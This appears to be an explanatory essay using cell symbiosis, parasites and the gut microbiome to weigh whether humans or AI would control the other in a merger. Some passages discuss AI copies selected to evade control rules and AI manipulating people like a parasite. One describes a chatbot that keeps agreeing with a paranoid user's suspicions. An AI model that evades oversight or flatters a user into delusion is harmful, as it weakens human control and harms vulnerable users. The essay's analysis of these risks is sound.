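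For humans to become an organelle, AI would have to keep needing them after they lost control, and the two would have to reproduce together. That might happen if AI took over the choice of its successors while it still depended on human labour, and if it also gained the influence over human inheritance that Rainey imagines. The evidence from AI companies shows AI taking over much of the work of making new models, but it doesn't show human reproduction becoming tied to that process.

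## Where does the comparison with cells fail?

Rainey and Hochberg concede that "the analogy is not perfect", because people made AI, whereas the archaeon did not make the bacterium. Other differences weaken the organelle claim, the host claim or both more than this one does.

### Copies that do not decay

Mitochondria lost genes partly because their DNA picks up copying errors. A computer can copy a model's weights perfectly and check each copy against the original. An AI in the organelle's place therefore wouldn't shrink through bad copying, which weakens the claim that humans would be the host. The claim that humans would be the organelle doesn't have this problem. People pass on skills by teaching, and a skill that nobody practises can vanish within a generation or two, so Slonczewski's picture of gradual loss fits people better than machines.

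Perfect copying also gives people a power that no biological host has. *Cognition spaces*, by Ricard Solé, Hochberg and four other researchers, points out that people can pause, reset or restart an AI system without loss to the system. A company that regrets an update can restore the old version, but only if someone has kept the old file and still controls the computers.

AI models can also mix across lines of descent. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes developers merging models and attaching adapters, small add-on files of weights trained for a particular task. If one company tunes a model for legal work and another tunes the same model for French, averaging the two sets of weights may produce a model that does both jobs fairly well. Open Forum compares this exchange to bacteria acquiring genes from one another. Animal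 mitochondria exchange very little genetic material this way because they normally come from one parent.

Mixing counts against both claims because it breaks the link that strict inheritance creates between a symbiont's success and its host's. If one family's AI absorbed parts of other families' AI and passed on parts of itself, its success would no longer depend on that family. The family and its AI would hardly be a unit, so neither could be the other's host or organelle. A law could forbid mixing, but families would be tempted to break it whenever a merged model worked better.

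### How fast humans could change

Suppose that a gene variant makes people slightly better at living with AI, so that each copy of it leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the alternative. In the simplest model, called genic selection, that advantage, s, stays constant. If p₀ is the variant's share of the population at the start and p₁ its share at the end, the number of generations needed is about

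t = (1/s) × ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))]

For the variant to rise from 1% to 99%, its ratio to the alternative has to go from 1:99 to 99:1, an increase of 99 × 99 = 9,801 times. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, and dividing by 0.01 gives 919 generations. At 27 years per generation, that is about 25,000 years, which is roughly the time since the height of the last ice age. Developers replace leading AI models within months. The table assumes a new one every four months:

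| Advantage of the variant | Human generations | Years | AI models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 919 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 5% | 184 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 92 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

A rarer variant takes longer to spread. With a 1% advantage, one that starts at one copy in a million takes about 1,840 generations, or 50,000 years, and chance may well eliminate it first.

Lo and Zhao prove a general version of this point by comparing three kinds of evolution. With natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited type is rare at the start. If individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, they can adapt without waiting for a rare type to spread. They adapt faster still if they generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This ranking holds as long as learning is effective enough.

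AI development already uses both of the faster methods. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes, AI can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Lo and Zhao describe a September 2026 search in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents tried different approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. The agents shared what they found, built on the promising results and reached a solution in about 88 hours. But adding variants has diminishing returns. Even in the most favourable case in Lo and Zhao's model, going from 100 variants to 1,000 speeds up adaptation by only about as much as going from ten to 100.

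The calculation for a single gene understates how fast humans could change in traits that many genes affect, because many useful variants are already common. Breeders estimate the change per generation by multiplying a trait's heritability by the amount by which parents exceed the population average. If heritability is 0.3 and parents, counted once for each child, exceed the average by 0.1 standard deviations, the population shifts by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.3 in ten generations. For a trait like height, that would be about two centimetres in 270 years. Biologists could measure that change, but developers would have replaced their models about 800 times in the same period.

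Any integration of humans with AI in the next century or so would therefore have to be learned or institutional. This weakens the organelle claim, because the bacterium's dependence became part of its DNA, while human dependence on AI would consist of habits, jobs and laws. The children of the most dependent parents would still be born with much the same abilities as their ancestors. Rob Brooks has reviewed how AI might affect human evolution, including brain size, attention spans and personality. According to Neuroscience News, his review suggests that cultural effects may outweigh genetic ones in the near term.

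The speed difference weakens the host claim too. *Paramecium* controls its algae through evolved mechanisms that work without anyone maintaining them. Human control over AI consists partly of habits, jobs and laws, which people can lose as quickly as they built them. The microbes that formed the complex cell were much closer in speed. Both probably reproduced within hours to weeks, so each could evolve in response to the other.

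### Partners that can see a merger coming

Unlike the archaeon and the bacterium, people can debate a merger with AI, regulate it and refuse to take part. According to a press release that the German science news service idw published on Rainey and Hochberg's paper, whether humans and AI merge will depend less on technology than on societies, governments and institutions. This is a serious difficulty for the organelle claim, which holds that selection could subordinate humans without anyone choosing it. It is less of a problem for the host claim, which already relies on human decisions.

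A group can limit its use of technology and still grow. Amish churches in North America decide together which machines their members may use, and many forbid cars and mains electricity. The Amish population nevertheless doubles about every 20 years, mainly because families are large and most children stay Amish. Meanwhile, many of the most technologically advanced countries have too few births to replace their populations. The Amish have large families for religious and cultural reasons, so their growth doesn't show that avoiding technology raises fertility. But it casts doubt on the assumption that people with AI would have more descendants than people without.

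People could also use foresight to bring a merger about. Rainey's example begins with a law, and a government that wanted children to inherit their parents' AI could pass one far faster than bacteria in a pond could evolve into a new organism. So human foresight makes the outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't rule out a merger.

People can also foresee a danger and still fail to prevent it. Müller and colleagues point out that before the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists knew the routes by which new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. They want governments to regulate evolving AI before a comparable disaster.

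Rules can even select for AI systems that evade them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares incomplete control over AI reproduction to antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria to multiply. If a rule stopped 99% of unauthorised copies, any further copies would descend from the 1% that got through. Selection would occur only if those copies could reproduce and pass on whatever let them escape. This risk is a good reason to check whether a rule is working instead of assuming that a strict one is enough.

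### Many people in many roles

Both claims treat humanity as one partner and AI as the other. In Daily Maverick (2025), Brooks criticises predictions that set all humans against a single, unified AI. He thinks the spread of AI into so many uses looks more like that of microbes, plants and animals across a landscape.

People also have very different relationships with AI. Developers choose which models have successors, so they resemble breeders. Users can usually switch to another assistant, but they have little say in what the assistants are like. If an AI system sets an employee's shifts and targets, the employee may have to follow it or look for another job. An engineer might be in all three positions in one day, helping to choose her company's next model in the morning, doing tasks assigned by an AI system in the afternoon and asking a chatbot about her child's fever at night.

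A mitochondrion belongs to one cell at a time, and nearly all the mitochondria in a cell have the same relationship with its nucleus. The engineer, however, belongs to both a firm and a family. If each became a composite with its own AI, she could take orders from AI at work while deciding at home which AI her children inherited. Her interests would also conflict, since a rule that made the firm's AI more profitable might leave her less time to have children.

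This weakens both claims as statements about humanity, though each could still be right about some people. In the bicycle firm, for example, the owners control the AI that directs their employees. But a few companies' control over AI reproduction would not make humanity as a whole the host.

Someone who expects a merger could answer that this variety of human-AI arrangements belongs to an early stage. The ancestors of the complex cell also lived among many other microbes, and only one of their partnerships gave rise to the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Competition might similarly leave only one kind of human-AI arrangement. But that would require human-AI composites that reproduce and displace the others. Until such composites exist, "humans" is too broad a category to label as host or organelle.

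### Why biology cannot say how people would fare

As far as anyone knows, a mitochondrion has no feelings and nothing is good or bad for it, so biologists can fully describe its loss of independence without asking whether it is worse off. A human in a similar role would have a life that went well or badly, and the history of the cell offers no way to tell which. This difference undermines the common assumption that being the organelle would be a misfortune and being the host a success, but it doesn't weaken the claim that humans would be the host, or the claim that they would be the organelle, as a prediction about control.

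Evolutionary success, measured by number of descendants, is a poor guide to welfare. The ancestor of mitochondria left a vast number of descendants, which live in nearly every animal, plant and fungus. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any species of wild bird, but most of those raised for meat spend a few weeks in crowded sheds before slaughter.

Being the host could be unpleasant too. A family might control its AI completely and still find it a burden to maintain, especially if the law required the family to pass it on. Some people might be content with a subordinate role if it was safe and undemanding. If humans were the host, AI would be the organelle, and nobody knows whether AI systems can have welfare.

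Rainey touches on this when he discusses a different transition, in which human groups would come to live like bee colonies. One line would do all the reproducing, and everyone else would serve it. He calls the prospect "truly horrific when viewed from the stance of currently extant humans". That describes the view of humans alive now, and people born into such a society might not share it. But people can get used to bad conditions, so their acceptance wouldn't show that they were living well.

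Research on employees, soldiers or prisoners is more useful here than research on cells, because it can at least measure how subordination affects beings with welfare. The Whitehall studies of British civil servants linked low control over one's work to a higher risk of heart disease, although junior and senior staff also differed in income and upbringing.

### The mitochondrion as a secure partner

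Some people find the mitochondrion's history encouraging. In an essay on the Node, a community site for developmental biologists, a molecular geneticist writes that when the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, "a deal was struck". The bacterium supplied energy and received a stable environment. A stronger version of this view is that mutual dependence is the best protection people could have, because if AI could not work without humans, it could not harm them without harming itself.

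There is some truth in this. The mitochondrial line has lasted about two billion years, the cell supplies nearly all of its proteins, and most complex cells die if their mitochondria fail. Scientific American's *Mitochondria are more than powerhouses* calls mitochondria the "motherboard" of the cell. Their signals affect which genes in the nucleus are active, and badly damaged mitochondria can release proteins that cause the cell to kill itself. The organelle in a merger can therefore have great influence.

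But "deal" suggests that two parties agreed to terms. The early partnership probably involved a long conflict, and Lynch and colleagues showed that the two could have become dependent on each other even if neither benefited.

The cell also protects mitochondria only as a group, and routinely destroys individual ones. One well-studied process works as follows:

1. A healthy mitochondrion keeps an electrical charge across its inner membrane, which lets it draw in a protein called PINK1 and break it down.
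2. A damaged mitochondrion loses the charge, so PINK1 builds up on its surface.
3. PINK1 activates another protein, Parkin, which helps to cover the surface with chemical tags.
4. The cell wraps the tagged mitochondrion in a membrane, digests it and reuses the materials.

Some cells destroy healthy mitochondria as well. Human red blood cells get rid of all their mitochondria as they mature, and then get energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen. In most animals, a fertilised egg also eliminates the sperm's mitochondria. Evolution can also reduce mitochondria throughout a species. In *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, they have shrunk to tiny remnants that have no DNA and supply no energy.

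The hopeful reading is right that a dependent partner can last, but humanity might be secure while individual humans were not. An AI-run system that needed human labour would have a reason to keep its workers healthy, but no comparable reason to look after people too old or ill to work. In human societies, affection and legal rights protect such people, but a cell has neither to protect its organelles. Mutual dependence alone would not make the organelle's role acceptable to people.

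### Parasites

Biologists study other symbiotic relationships that could be compared to the one between humans and AI. In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe a continuum from antagonism to cooperation. They also repeat some of the earliest artificial life experiments, which Nils Aall Barricelli began in 1953.

Barricelli's world was a row of 512 spaces in a computer's memory, each empty or holding a number. At each step, a number copied itself as many spaces away as its own value, to the right if it was positive and to the left if it was negative. If it landed where another number had been, it could make an extra copy, and when two numbers arrived at the same space, a rule determined what happened to them. Groups of numbers began to reproduce together, and some could repair themselves after damage. Others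 became parasites that could reproduce only alongside a host group, which did not always survive. The same simple copying rules produced both cooperation and parasitism, so digital things that are closely associated have no built-in tendency to become partners.

Parasites can also manipulate hosts far more complex than themselves. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a virus with only five genes. It infects an animal's brain, can make the animal aggressive, and spreads through saliva when the animal bites. AI might likewise influence people harmfully without being more intelligent than they are.

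We can learn little about this danger from the history of the cell, because the partners in that history came to reproduce together. Parasitism is a closer comparison, because a parasite can exploit its host while remaining separate from it. A social media feed, for example, might take up hours of a person's day without being passed on to their children. Parasitism is a weaker comparison for reproduction, because a virus makes its host's cells copy it, while most AI models run because somebody pays for the computing. The people who pay may be profiting from the harm.

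### Gut microbes

The gut microbiome, the community of microbes in a person's intestines, more closely resembles how people use AI now. It contains hundreds of species and changes with diet, illness and antibiotics. Babies get many of their first gut microbes from their mothers, then pick up others from food, their surroundings and the people they live with. Similarly, most people use several AI systems, replace them often and adopt the ones that friends and colleagues use.

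Rainey notes that people could evolve as single units with microbes inherited from their mothers only if no other microbes colonized them after birth. He thinks medical practice could make this inheritance more reliable. Without reliable inheritance, microbes can affect a person's health, and even how many children they have, while the person and the microbes remain separate units.

The microbiome also shows that dependence can be partial. Mice raised without any microbes can live and breed, but they need extra vitamins and their immune systems develop poorly. A human society that lost its AI might similarly carry on but be worse at some things. The cell is a poor model for this partial dependence, because most complex cells can't survive without mitochondria.

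The comparison fails on ownership. A company that owns a widely used AI model can change it for millions of people at once, whereas no company runs everyone's gut bacteria or can replace them overnight. This makes dependence on AI much riskier than dependence on gut bacteria.

### Human-AI pairs and the ideas they share

Solé and colleagues leave reproduction aside and sort human-AI pairs by how closely the two work together. In an instrumental pair, a person directs a simple system such as a robot vacuum. In a co-operative pair, a person works with a capable AI for as long as their goals overlap. In an integrated pair, the person and the AI are so closely connected that perception and decisions are spread across both.

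In an integrated pair, close contact may help the person catch mistakes sooner if they can still check and correct what the pair does. If they can't, the pair becomes what Solé and colleagues call a "humanbot". This can happen to highly intelligent people, perhaps because they are isolated or have become too attached to a chatbot that keeps encouraging them. Suppose a man suspects his neighbours of plotting against him and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot agrees that their behaviour is odd, so he watches them more closely and returns with new "evidence" for it to agree with.

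This explains how a person can lose control within weeks, without a new kind of individual forming and without the AI gaining power over anyone else. One person may stay in charge while another using the same model does not. Cells have no counterpart to this, because the nucleus's control over mitochondria doesn't depend on anything like a person's mood or friendships. The classification does not measure how common humanbots are, so it can't support a general claim about whether people are in control.

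Solé and colleagues also outline a model in which humans and language models both pick up memes and pass them on. The exposure of either group to a meme, E, changes at the rate

dE/dt = α(Nx − E)

Here N is the rate at which new material appears, x is the meme's share of it, and α is how quickly old exposure fades. Solé and colleagues make α larger for humans, who favour recent material, than for language models, which retain more of the past.

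Suppose a rumour stops circulating, and human exposure to it then halves every month while the models' exposure halves every year. After six months, human exposure is below 2% of its original level, while the models' is still at 71%. The models could then reintroduce a rumour that people had almost forgotten. These rates are invented, and Solé and colleagues have not fitted their model to data.

In this comparison, humans and AI are both hosts, and the memes are the symbionts. Solé and colleagues liken memes to transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome and occasionally become useful to it. A meme can spread because people and machines both repeat it, even if it benefits neither. Human culture could therefore drift away from human interests even if AI has no aims of its own and doesn't take control. When ideas spread this way, there may be no partner in charge,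 though the history of the cell would lead us to look for one.
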